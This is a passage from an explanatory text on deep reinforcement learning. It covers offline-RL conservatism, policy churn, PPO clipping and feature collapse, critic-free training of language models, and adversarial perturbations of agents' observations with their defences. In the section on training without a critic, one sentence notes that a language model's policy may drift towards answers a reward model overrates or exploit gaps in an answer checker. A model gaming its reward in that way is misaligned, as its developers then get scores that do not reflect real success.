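### Caution, tuning and missing data

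All three approaches can be too cautious when good actions are rare. If a policy always picks the same action, the CQL penalty in the formula above is $\alpha$ when that action makes up half the data and $9\alpha$ when it makes up a tenth. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance fell on two robots as the share of random data grew. This fits the formula, though more random data can also mean fewer good examples to learn from.

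IQL has a similar difficulty. If torque 1 makes up only 1% of the data, $\tau = 0.9$ gives $V = 0.83$ instead of 9. Raising $\tau$ would help in this example, but *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high $\tau$ reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%, and that leaving out reward normalisation reduced it by 17.2%.

The main setting in BCQ and TD3+BC controls how far the policy may move from the data. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used $\alpha = 0.2$ in TD3+BC for a pair of robot hands because it worked better than the standard 2.5. BCQ sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah after slight changes to its settings. Such sensitivity is a bigger problem offline because the obvious way to choose a setting is to try the resulting policy, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

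Even with suitable settings, the trained policies can be unreliable. Fujimoto and Gu compared the worst of ten test episodes with the average. The gap was small for online TD3 but large for every offline method they tested, including their own. Returns also changed between the last few tests of a run, so the outcome depended on when training stopped. They suspect this happens because the policies reach states the data do not contain.

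No method can fully make up for missing data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy collected all the data, existing methods failed to outperform that policy. According to the theory surveyed in *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), some problems need an impractical amount of data even if the data cover everything any policy could reach and the function class can represent every policy's values. Under the same conditions, these problems become solvable if the data consist of complete trajectories.

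Recent theory also suggests that staying near a known policy and lowering uncertain values (pessimism) work best together. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, studied tabular Q-learning with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Without pessimism, their upper bound on the data required contains a factor of $e^{\eta H(H+1)}$, where $H$ is the episode length and a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. For $\eta = 0.1$, this factor is about 60,000 at ten steps and over $10^{18}$ at twenty. Adding pessimism removes it from the bound. Because the bounds are upper limits, the version without pessimism may need less data than its bound implies.

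### The scale of the values

TD3+BC divides the value term in the actor's loss by the mean of $|Q|$ so that multiplying all rewards by ten changes nothing, but adding a constant to the rewards still matters. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 100 without changing which action is best. If the values averaged 10 before, the value term's weight $\lambda$ falls to an eleventh of what it was, and the actor does little more than imitate the actions in the dataset.

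Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, instead divide by the mean of $|Q - V|$, which such a constant does not affect. With the same critic and the best single cloning weight for all environments, this raised average success from 29.5% to 49.3%. Changing only how the actor uses the values can therefore make a large difference.

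Their critic also avoids unseen actions. It makes $Q$ and $V$ as small as possible while keeping $Q(s,a) \ge r + \gamma V(s')$ and $V(s) \ge Q(s,a)$ for the recorded transitions. In the torque example this requires $V \ge 1 + 0.9V$, so the smallest allowed value is 10. The method needs no target network.

The agent succeeded 47.5% of the time on a task where a four-legged robot crosses a giant maze, compared with 4% for IQL and 26% for ReBRAC, a newer method that keeps the actor near the data. The comparison is not entirely even, because the baseline scores followed different reporting rules. The agent also remained stable with batches of up to 8,192 transitions, whereas the success rates of two recent agents with ordinary bootstrapped targets fell to zero at batch sizes of 2,048 to 4,096.

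### Several agents learning together

With several agents, a combination of actions can be missing from the data even if each action is common. Suppose two robots carry a table and always turn left together or right together. The data contain many left and right turns for each robot, but no case of one turning left while the other turns right.

Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that small departures from the data could severely damage performance in teams of agents. Training the actor as in TD3+BC, which can be the better choice for a single agent, did worse than IQL-style weighted imitation.

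Lee and colleagues also compared ways of combining the agents' separate values into one team value. Adding the values was stable, but in a small game it led the team to a safe reward of 7 when 8 was available. A neural network that mixed the values found the better option, but its estimates grew exponentially when two simulated ants learned from expert data. They say this can happen when the mixing network magnifies changes in the agents' values by more than $1/\gamma$, so that errors grow with each round of bootstrapping. The inflated values also enlarge the actors' gradients. Subtracting the batch average from the actor's value term and dividing by its average size kept those gradients bounded. Their full method also rescales the critic's loss, without changing the values that solve the learning equation.

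### Returning to online training

Once the agent can act again, experience can correct its errors, but it may behave badly first. The robot in the example would have to apply torque 2 to learn that it is useless. An overcautious agent could underestimate values instead. Suppose it values a recorded action at 4 when the action is worth 10, and then tries a new action worth 6. If new data raise its estimate for the new action to 6 before its estimate for the recorded action recovers, the agent switches to the worse action.

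Old data can also slow the correction. After 10,000 new steps on top of a million recorded ones, a random batch of 256 contains only two or three new transitions. A cloning term adds to the delay by pulling the actor towards old actions after it has found better ones. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) relaxes this constraint, partly to make online fine-tuning stable.

As new transitions arrive, IQL can keep training with the same losses, and Kostrikov and colleagues report strong performance after online fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues report that their normalised multi-agent method stays stable during the switch from offline to online training.

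## How one small update can change behaviour, and how policy steps are limited

A value-based agent acts on the ranking of its estimates, so a tiny error can change what it does when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose the best action is worth 1.0 and the next best 0.9, which is an action gap of 0.1. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{2} \approx 0.14$. The wrong action wins whenever that difference outweighs the gap, which has a probability of

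$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.1}{0.1\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.24,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Errors that both actions share do no such harm. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors, the wrong action wins only about 1.3% of the time.

Action gaps in trained agents can be much smaller than this. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement from the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a Double DQN agent's action values averaged 15 and its action gap averaged 0.04. Independent errors of 1% of the value, or 0.15, would rank the worse of two such actions higher 43% of the time. Each mistake would lower the expected discounted return by only 0.04 if the agent acted well afterwards, so the greedy action can change often without much effect on the score.

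### Policy churn

Policy churn is a change of the greedy action in states outside the training batch. An update can cause it because all states share the network's weights. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured it on 15 Atari games with three seeds each. They counted how often the greedy actions of the current network and its delayed copy differed in states from the replay buffer, when the copy was exactly one update old.

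A single update on 32 transitions changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN. For R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network and much bigger batches, the figure was about 6%. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but it takes about one. At that rate, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times over ten million updates.

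Most of these changes cannot be improvements. In *Pong*, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions after the agent had reached arguably optimal play. This is possible because many states have more than one equally good action. For example, moving up and then left may lead to the same place as moving left and then up.

To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames on five games and then changed one part of the training. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data distribution and when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns. Bootstrapping is therefore not the main cause, which distinguishes churn from the divergence and inflation described in earlier sections. Churn fell dramatically when they trained only a linear function on top of frozen features. Their best explanation is that churn comes from noisy updates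 combined with a deep network in which each update can affect every state.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula for the change. If the agent updates its estimate for $(s,a)$ with learning rate $\eta$ and TD error $\delta$, the estimate for another pair $(\bar s, \bar a)$ changes by about

$$\eta\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^\top\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a).$$

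The change is large when the TD error is large or when the two estimates depend on the weights in similar ways. If the best action's estimated value is 0.04 above another's, as in the *Seaquest* example, an update that lowers the first value by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.03 reverses their order.

In an actor-critic agent, unintended changes in the critic and the actor can also affect each other. A change in the critic alters the direction of the actor's update. The actor's unintended changes then alter the actions in the critic's targets, which affects the next critic update. Tang and Berseth call this the chain effect. Their method, CHAIN, trains on the usual batch while penalising changes in the network's outputs on a separate batch. They report fewer unintended changes and better learning in several kinds of agent, including offline ones, and larger benefits from wider and deeper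 networks.

### Churn as a source of exploration

Reducing churn may also remove useful variety from the agent's behaviour. In many Atari games, Double DQN learned well without any random actions after the first 2% of training. Schaul and colleagues then held the acting policy fixed for 120,000 frames at a time, between refreshes of the delayed copy. This sometimes lowered scores even when the agent still took occasional random actions. Without random actions, performance collapsed in most games.

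Changes to the network can make an agent explore by preferring a new action in many similar states for some time, whereas the next greedy move often undoes a single random one. The new actions also tend to have nearly the best estimated value. This helps in games where a bad move is fatal, but may leave the agent stuck where it needs to try something that looks worse.

Much of the churn is unnecessary even for exploration. In a further test, refreshing the acting network about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the exploration benefit, although some games gained from more frequent refreshes. An agent can therefore act on a policy that does not change with every update, as long as the gaps between refreshes are not too long.

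### Widening the gap

Advantage learning makes flips less likely by lowering the values of inferior actions. It subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of each action's shortfall from its target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow y(s,a) - \alpha\big(\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\big).$$

The best action has no shortfall, so its value stays the same. For another action whose target is $g$ lower, the final gap $G$ satisfies $G = g + \alpha G$, so $G = g/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a gap of 0.1 becomes 1.0, so a later disturbance of 0.5 no longer changes the greedy action. But if the target ranks the actions wrongly, the method widens the wrong gap by the same factor.

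Schaul and colleagues found substantially less churn with advantage learning, and the reduction was associated with larger gaps between action values. The agent could still learn without random actions, so the remaining churn was enough for exploration in those tests.

Nagarajan and colleagues' 2026 method changes how an update is shared between actions. Their mean-expansion layer takes the network's usual outputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and turns them into action values by adding a multiple of their mean:

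$$Q_i = z_i + \frac{k}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j.$$

With two actions and $k = 2$, the layer turns outputs of 3 and 1 into values of 7 and 5. Both rise by 4, so the difference between the actions is still 2. The layer has no weights of its own and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

A table with two actions shows why this could make their ranking more stable. An ordinary update that raises one action's value by 1 leaves the other unchanged, so the difference between them changes by 1. With the layer and $k = 2$, every output affects both values. An update that raises the chosen action's value by 1 also raises the other's by 0.8, so the difference changes by only 0.2. If the error applies to the whole state, such as a reward that either action would have earned, the ranking is less likely to change by accident.

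On 57 Atari games with five seeds each, DQN with this layer and $k = n$ reached ordinary DQN's best interquartile mean after just under 20 million steps, within 40% of the training time. It overestimated less in every game, and in most games it had a larger relative action gap (the gap divided by the average size of the action values).

The relative gap is harder to interpret than the plain gap because the new agent's values were much smaller. If the average value falls from 20 to 10 while the gap stays at 0.04, the relative gap doubles, but an error of 0.05 can still change the action. The result does suggest that differences between actions make up a larger share of what the network represents. Nagarajan and colleagues say they do not yet have a mechanistic explanation for either the larger gaps or the lower overestimation.

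The layer also needs a suitable value of $k$. In three Atari games and a lunar landing task, performance dropped sharply when $k$ was too large for the learning rate. Regularised dueling Q-learning, which learns a shared value with additional weights and a penalty on their outputs, scored higher on the full set of games than the mean-expansion layer, whose main advantage is its simplicity.

### Policies one update apart

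Churn measures how many actions change, but not how much those changes hurt performance. Thousands of changes may be harmless in *Pong*, while a walking robot can fall after one bad movement. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss in performance directly for simulated robots.

1. They trained TD3, SAC and PPO with 20 seeds each and saved ten policies from every run, 600 policies in all.
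2. From each saved policy, they made 1,000 separate single updates, each with a different batch of data.
3. They ran every updated policy for up to 1,000 steps from the same starting state and recorded its return.

The simulator and the tested policies were deterministic, so the differences in return came only from the updates. For many policies, up to roughly 10% of updates gave less than half the most common return. Two policies with the same average return could differ greatly in how often this happened. One hopping policy had a fast, curved gait that often failed after an update, while another with a similar return hopped upright and was very stable.

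Rahn and colleagues then compared successful and failing versions of the same policies. For each robot, they chose ten TD3 policies already known to be prone to such failures. The two versions usually collected rewards at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. On Walker2d the robot fell, which ended the episode. On HalfCheetah it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. An average return can therefore fail to show that a policy has little margin for error, even though it works well almost all the time.

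Fragile policies often had safer ones nearby. Rahn and colleagues took pairs of policies and averaged their weights in different proportions. They almost never found a region of very low return between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two, but they often found one between policies from different runs. Within a run, it should be possible to move from a fragile policy to a more stable one without crossing a region of very low return.

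To find such a path, one procedure tested each TD3 update before accepting it. It estimated the average of the worst returns after a further update, starting from the current policy and then from the proposed one, and rejected the proposal if the second average was too far below the first. Over 40 updates, this reduced the chance of a large drop more than ordinary TD3 did. But every decision required many trial updates and test episodes, which is practical in a fast simulator but much less practical on a real robot.

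*Moments Matter* (2026) follows up this work with a correction to PPO based on predicted distributions of returns. It reports that the correction narrowed the spread of returns after an update by up to 75% on Walker2d. The correction addresses the same fragility during training, so users don't have to accept or reject each update by hand.

### Policy gradients and trust regions

PPO is a policy gradient method, so it adjusts the policy directly. Its actor outputs a probability for each action. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the action's value minus the average value under the current policy. Leaving out discounting, the gradient of the expected return is

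$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,A(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

A step in this direction makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two equally likely actions are worth 101 and 99, their advantages are +1 and −1. Using advantages instead of raw values removes the shared 100, which would add noise to the update without helping to choose between the actions.

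Step size matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because a bad policy update also spoils the next batch of data. Limiting the change in weights gives little protection, because the effect of that change on the policy depends on the input. If the probability of an action is $1/(1+e^{-wx})$ and $w$ rises from 0 to 0.1, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.52 for a feature $x = 1$, but from 0.50 to 0.99 for $x = 50$.

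Trust region methods therefore limit the change in the policy's output. The best known, TRPO, looks for the policy that most improves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,A(s,a)\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

subject to a limit on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. The ratio $\rho$ corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the recorded actions. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ:

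$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}.$$

Changing the probabilities of two actions from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a KL divergence of 0.02. The theory behind limiting policy steps guarantees an improvement only if the new policy stays close enough to the old one and the advantage estimates are accurate.

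A limit on the average divergence can still allow a large change in a few states. With a limit of 0.01, the policy could have a divergence of 1 in one state out of a hundred and stay the same in the others. In that state, the probability of an action could rise from 0.5 to about 0.97. If a robot has to regain its balance in that state, the change could make it fall even though the update met the limit.

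### What PPO's clipping does

PPO replaces TRPO's explicit constraint with an objective that ordinary gradient methods can optimise. It collects a batch of data, then makes several passes over it while maximising

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces a ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and one below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the probability of a recorded action has grown to 1.5 times its old value. If the advantage is +1, the objective uses the smaller of 1.5 and 1.2, which is the constant 1.2, so this sample no longer pushes the probability up. If the advantage is −1, the objective uses the smaller of −1.5 and −1.2, which is −1.5. This term still depends on the ratio, so its gradient pushes the probability back down.

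| Advantage | Ratio | Without clipping | With clipping | Value used | Effect of this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the probability |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

Once the ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction, the sample's gradient becomes zero, while a change in the wrong direction still produces a correction. A zero gradient does not pull the ratio back to the limit of 1.2 if it has gone past. One large step can take it past, because clipping does not weaken the sample's gradient before the ratio reaches the limit. The optimiser's running average of past gradients may then keep moving the weights in the same direction.

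Other samples can also push the ratio further. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *No Representation, No Trust* with two states and two actions, where the policy has only one working feature. Suppose the feature is 3 in state $x$ and 1 in state $y$, both actions start with a probability of 0.5, and the same action has a positive advantage in both states. The odds of that action in $x$ are then always the cube of its odds in $y$.

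The sample from $x$ stops contributing to the gradient when the action's probability there reaches 0.6, a ratio of 1.2. The sample from $y$ continues to contribute until the action's probability in $y$ reaches 0.6, where the odds are 1.5. By then the odds in $x$ are $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$, a probability of 0.77 and a ratio of 1.54. With a feature of 10 in $x$, the probability there would reach 0.98, even though clipping worked as designed on each sample.

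Churn occurs because the network uses the same weights for different states, so an update for one state can also change its output in others. The problem is less severe in a network with richer features, which can change its output in one state with less effect on others. If the features of different states point in almost the same direction, nearly every update affects all of them.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also treats clipping and limits on policy change as separate controls. Its guarantees for PPO assume a limit on the KL divergence in addition to clipping. In practice, a program can approximate this limit by measuring the divergence and stopping its passes over a batch early. In this analysis, a tighter clip is not automatically safer, because a narrower range cuts off more of the gradient.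 For a fixed KL limit, the part of the error bound due to clipping grows with $(1+1/\epsilon)^2$, which is 36 for $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 121 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. This is an upper bound under strong assumptions about the critic and the data, so it does not predict how much a tighter clip will harm a neural PPO agent.

### When the features of a PPO agent collapse

Moalla and colleagues found that the poor features in their example can arise in ordinary training. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds per setting. PPO discards each batch after a few passes, so it reuses data much less than SAC at a high update-to-data ratio. Its networks still lost feature rank and plasticity, similar to the damage described earlier.

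In all tasks, the inputs to the activation functions in the actor's last hidden layer grew during training. The actor's feature rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot settings (four robots, each with two types of activation function). Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. More passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier, but it also happened with few passes if training lasted long enough.

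At the end of a collapse, nearly all neurons in the actor's last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input. The output then depended only on constant terms, so the agent used almost the same action probabilities in every state. These probabilities were spread widely over the actions, so a common check for overly narrow policies would have missed the problem. On *Phoenix*, the critic's feature rank was still high when the actor collapsed, so poor value estimates do not seem to have caused this failure.

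Clipping was least effective around the collapse, when it was most needed. The ratios below the clipping limit were then very far below it. Moalla and colleagues saw no clear relation between feature rank and these violations while the features were still rich. They describe a vicious circle in which poor features make clipping less effective at limiting policy change, and large policy changes damage the features further. By the time performance has collapsed, the actor has lost too much plasticity to recover.

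Their remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), limits changes inside the network as well. It adds the penalty

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\phi_\theta(s) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s)\|^2\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the vector of inputs to the activations of the last hidden layer, and "old" refers to the network that collected the batch. In 15 runs per game with different numbers of passes, the penalty prevented collapse on *Phoenix* and *NameThisGame*. It also kept more neurons active and reduced violations of the clipping limit.

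This is evidence that the features help cause the collapse, but it is not conclusive, because a penalty on changing the last hidden layer also slows changes in the policy. That slowing could prevent a collapse even if the features were only a symptom. Comparing this penalty with an equally strong one on the action probabilities would better separate the two explanations.

Sharing hidden layers between the actor and the critic helped on *Phoenix* and *NameThisGame*, where rewards are frequent, but made the features collapse on *Gravitar*, where rewards are rare. When Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards in *Phoenix*, sharing became harmful there too. Resetting the optimiser's running averages after each batch improved the features in some games but did not reliably prevent collapse. The networks were small and had no normalisation layers, so larger or normalised networks may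 behave differently.

### Language models and biased critics

Developers also use PPO and related algorithms to train language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the text generated so far, and the action is the next token. The reward often comes only at the end, for example when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. A long chain of reasoning can include thousands of actions before this single reward.

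PPO usually estimates advantages by combining TD errors from many later steps. With a critic $V$ and TD errors $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the estimate is

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a lower $\lambda$, the advantage estimate depends more on the critic and less on later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of 0.6 for a token ten places before the end, 0.006 at a hundred places, and practically zero at a thousand. The training signal for the early tokens of a long answer therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's value estimates for the text that follows them.

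Su and colleagues bound how strongly the critic's errors can then affect the actor. With $\gamma = 1$, their bound contains the factor $1 - \lambda^{H-1}$ for an answer of $H$ tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this factor is 0.40 for 11 tokens and 0.99 for 101. Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes it zero, because the estimate then uses the actual return and the critic's errors cancel on average, but it also makes the estimate noisier.

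Yuan and colleagues proposed value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) in 2025 to address both a biased critic and the fading reward in long reasoning. Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and can be badly wrong about unfinished ones. VC-PPO first trains the critic on returns from a fixed policy. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so that the final reward reaches every token undiminished, and a lower $\lambda$ for the actor to limit noise. Yuan and colleagues reported much better results than ordinary PPO on problems from a mathematics competition.

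### Training without a critic

Other methods remove the learned critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, generates several answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

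Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a useful step in a wrong solution becomes less likely along with the mistake. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives relatively more weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped this division in a 2025 variant.

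Without a critic there is no bootstrapping, so the deadly triad cannot make value estimates diverge. There is also no maximum over action values and no need for a target network or a minimum over critics. If the reward comes from a reward model, the policy can still move towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, much as DDPG's actor moves towards actions whose values its critic overestimates. A program that checks answers exactly leaves less room for this, though the policy may still exploit gaps in the check.

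### When sampling and training software disagree

Training data can still be off-policy when a method has no critic. Large training systems often generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Given the same weights, the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The training program then learns from text that a slightly different policy produced.

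Small differences between the two programs add up over a long answer. Suppose the logarithm of their probability ratio has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each token. Over 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation for the whole answer is $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in the probability ratio. In models that send each token through only some of their subnetworks, a rounding difference can also change which subnetworks process the token.

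PPO's clipping may not detect any of this. If the training program recomputes the old probabilities itself, the ratio $\rho$ starts at exactly 1, even where the sampling program used a different probability. Yao and colleagues proposed a correction in 2025 that multiplies each token's update by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(a \mid s)},\; C\right).$$

If a token has a probability of 0.3 in training and 0.1 in sampling, the full correction multiplies its update by 3. With $C = 2$, the update is multiplied by only 2. This is the importance sampling described in the section on divergence, but with capped weights. The cap prevents a few tokens from dominating the update but leaves some of the bias.

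Another approach reduces the mismatch at its source. In 2025, Qi and colleagues traced much of it to the BF16 number format and proposed using FP16 in both programs. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 stores ten bits of each number's fraction instead of seven, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. FP16 covers a smaller range of magnitudes, so the training program has to scale its gradients to keep them within range.

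Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), also from 2025 and developed by Alibaba's Qwen team, takes a different approach to unstable ratios. It clips one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of the answer's token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the probability of the whole answer rises by a factor of 2.7, but the geometric mean is only 1.001. Averaging in this way keeps the ratio on a similar scale for short and long answers and makes it less sensitive to a few unusual tokens, but it can also hide a large change in one important token.

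These corrections are hard to compare because chance differences between training runs can be as large as the gains, and few groups could afford to train a large language model with enough seeds to detect a small improvement. A mismatch in probabilities is easier to confirm because a researcher can run both programs on the same text with the same weights and compare the probabilities token by token.

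## How small changes to the agent's observations mislead it

After training ends, the agent's weights stop changing, but its observations can still be wrong. A position sensor may be slightly off, or someone may alter a camera image on purpose. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), altered observations are among the most extensively studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning.

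### The state-adversarial problem

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the problem that most later work uses by adding an adversary to the usual loop of states, actions and rewards.

1. The environment is in its true state $s$.
2. The adversary picks an altered observation $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$.
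3. The agent sees only $\hat s$ and chooses its action from that.
4. The reward and the next state depend on the action and the true state $s$.

In the experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation in which no input differs from its true value by more than $e$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $e = 1/255$ allows every pixel to change by one grey level. The adversary can represent a person or the worst error that a sensor might produce.

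Unlike the ordinary problem, the problem with an adversary may have no policy that is best in every state. Suppose an episode lasts one step and starts either in state A, where going left earns 1, or in state B, where going right earns 1. The adversary can make either state look like the other. A policy that goes left when it sees A and right when it sees B always earns 0, because the adversary swaps the two. Always going left earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and always going right does the reverse. Choosing left or right with equal probability earns 0.5 on average in each state. No policy is best in both states, and no deterministic policy does at least as well as the random one in both. Zhang and colleagues proved both points with a similar three-state example.

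They also proved a limit on the damage. The most that the adversary can take from a policy's value in any state is

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $D$ is the largest change in the action probabilities that a permitted alteration can cause, measured by total variation distance. For two actions, this distance is simply the change in the probability of either one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of $D$ is 19,802. No policy could lose more than 200 in such a task, so the bound tells us something only if $D$ is below about 0.01. For a greedy agent $D$ is either 0 or 1, because the action changes or it does not. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as a reason to keep the policy's output steady, not as a forecast of the loss.

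### How large an action gap has to be

A guarantee for greedy agents follows from the action gap. Suppose that altering the observation by at most $e$ changes each action value by at most $Le$, where $L$ measures how steeply the values respond to the input. In the worst case the best action's value falls by $Le$ and another action's value rises by $Le$, so the difference between them shrinks by $2Le$. The greedy action cannot change if

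$$\text{action gap} > 2Le.$$

If the gap is 0.3 and $L = 10$, then with $e = 1/255$ the right-hand side is $20/255 \approx 0.08$, so the action is safe. With $e = 8/255$ it is about 0.63, which exceeds the gap, so the guarantee no longer holds. An attack may still fail, because the two values may not move in opposite directions by the full amount. The guarantee here covers changes of up to $0.3/20 = 0.015$, or three whole grey levels.

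Changes this small matter because their effects can add up over the many pixels in an image. An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. If changing one pixel by one grey level shifts an action value by 0.0001, then changing every pixel by one level, with each change chosen to shift the value the same way, shifts it by about 0.7. Random noise has a much smaller effect because most of the small shifts cancel.

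The condition ensures that the agent's preferred action stays the same, even if that action is wrong. It depends on the ratio of the gap to $L$, so multiplying every value by ten does not make the agent more robust.

For a real network, a single $L$ for all observations is usually too pessimistic. Researchers instead compute bounds for each image, starting with the lowest and highest permitted value of every pixel and working out the lowest and highest possible output of each neuron, layer by layer. If a neuron computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.2, its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. If the best action's lowest possible value is above every other action's highest, no permitted alteration can change the choice. The share of frames that pass this kind of test is called the action certification rate.

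### Training agents to withstand alterations

Training on altered observations often fails as a defence. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early version that periodically adds altered states to the replay buffer, chosen to make the TD error as large as possible. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of a DQN's training frames in *Pong*, its normal score fell from 21 to 10, and it still lost every point under attack. PPO's normal return on the Hopper robot fell from 3,168 to 174.

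Zhang and colleagues added a smoothness penalty instead, which leaves the data alone and discourages the policy from reacting to permitted alterations. For DQN, with greedy action $a^*$, the penalty in each state is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\,\max_{a \neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}.$$

If $c = 0.1$ and the best action leads by 0.02 in the worst permitted image, the penalty is −0.02. Training lowers the penalty until the lead reaches 0.1. The penalty limits changes in the action distribution for PPO and in the action itself for DDPG.

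The following returns are for PPO with and without the penalty. The attacked columns give the lowest return under five attacks.

| Robot | PPO, normal | PPO, attacked | With penalty, normal | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Each row compares individual agents, but Zhang and colleagues also trained both versions at least 15 times per robot, and the penalty raised the median and both quartiles of the returns under attack. The size of the drop in return depended heavily on the attack. Random noise lowered ordinary PPO's return on Walker2d only from 4,620 to 4,480, and an attack guided by the agent's own critic had even less effect, but the strongest attack lowered it to 914. A defence tested only against weak attacks may therefore look much more robust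 than it is.

Other methods work with worst-case values. RADIAL (Oikarinen et al., 2021) computes the range each action's value can take and penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and the ranges of the other actions. WocaR (Liang et al., 2022) estimates the worst value the policy could get under attack and combines it with the usual learning target.

Another approach trains the adversary as well as the agent. When the agent's policy is fixed, choosing how to alter its observations is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the two. A learned adversary can plan over many steps, so it can make a change that does no immediate harm but sets up a damaging one later. The agent then trains against stronger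 attacks, but this requires training a second policy.

### The largest error instead of the average

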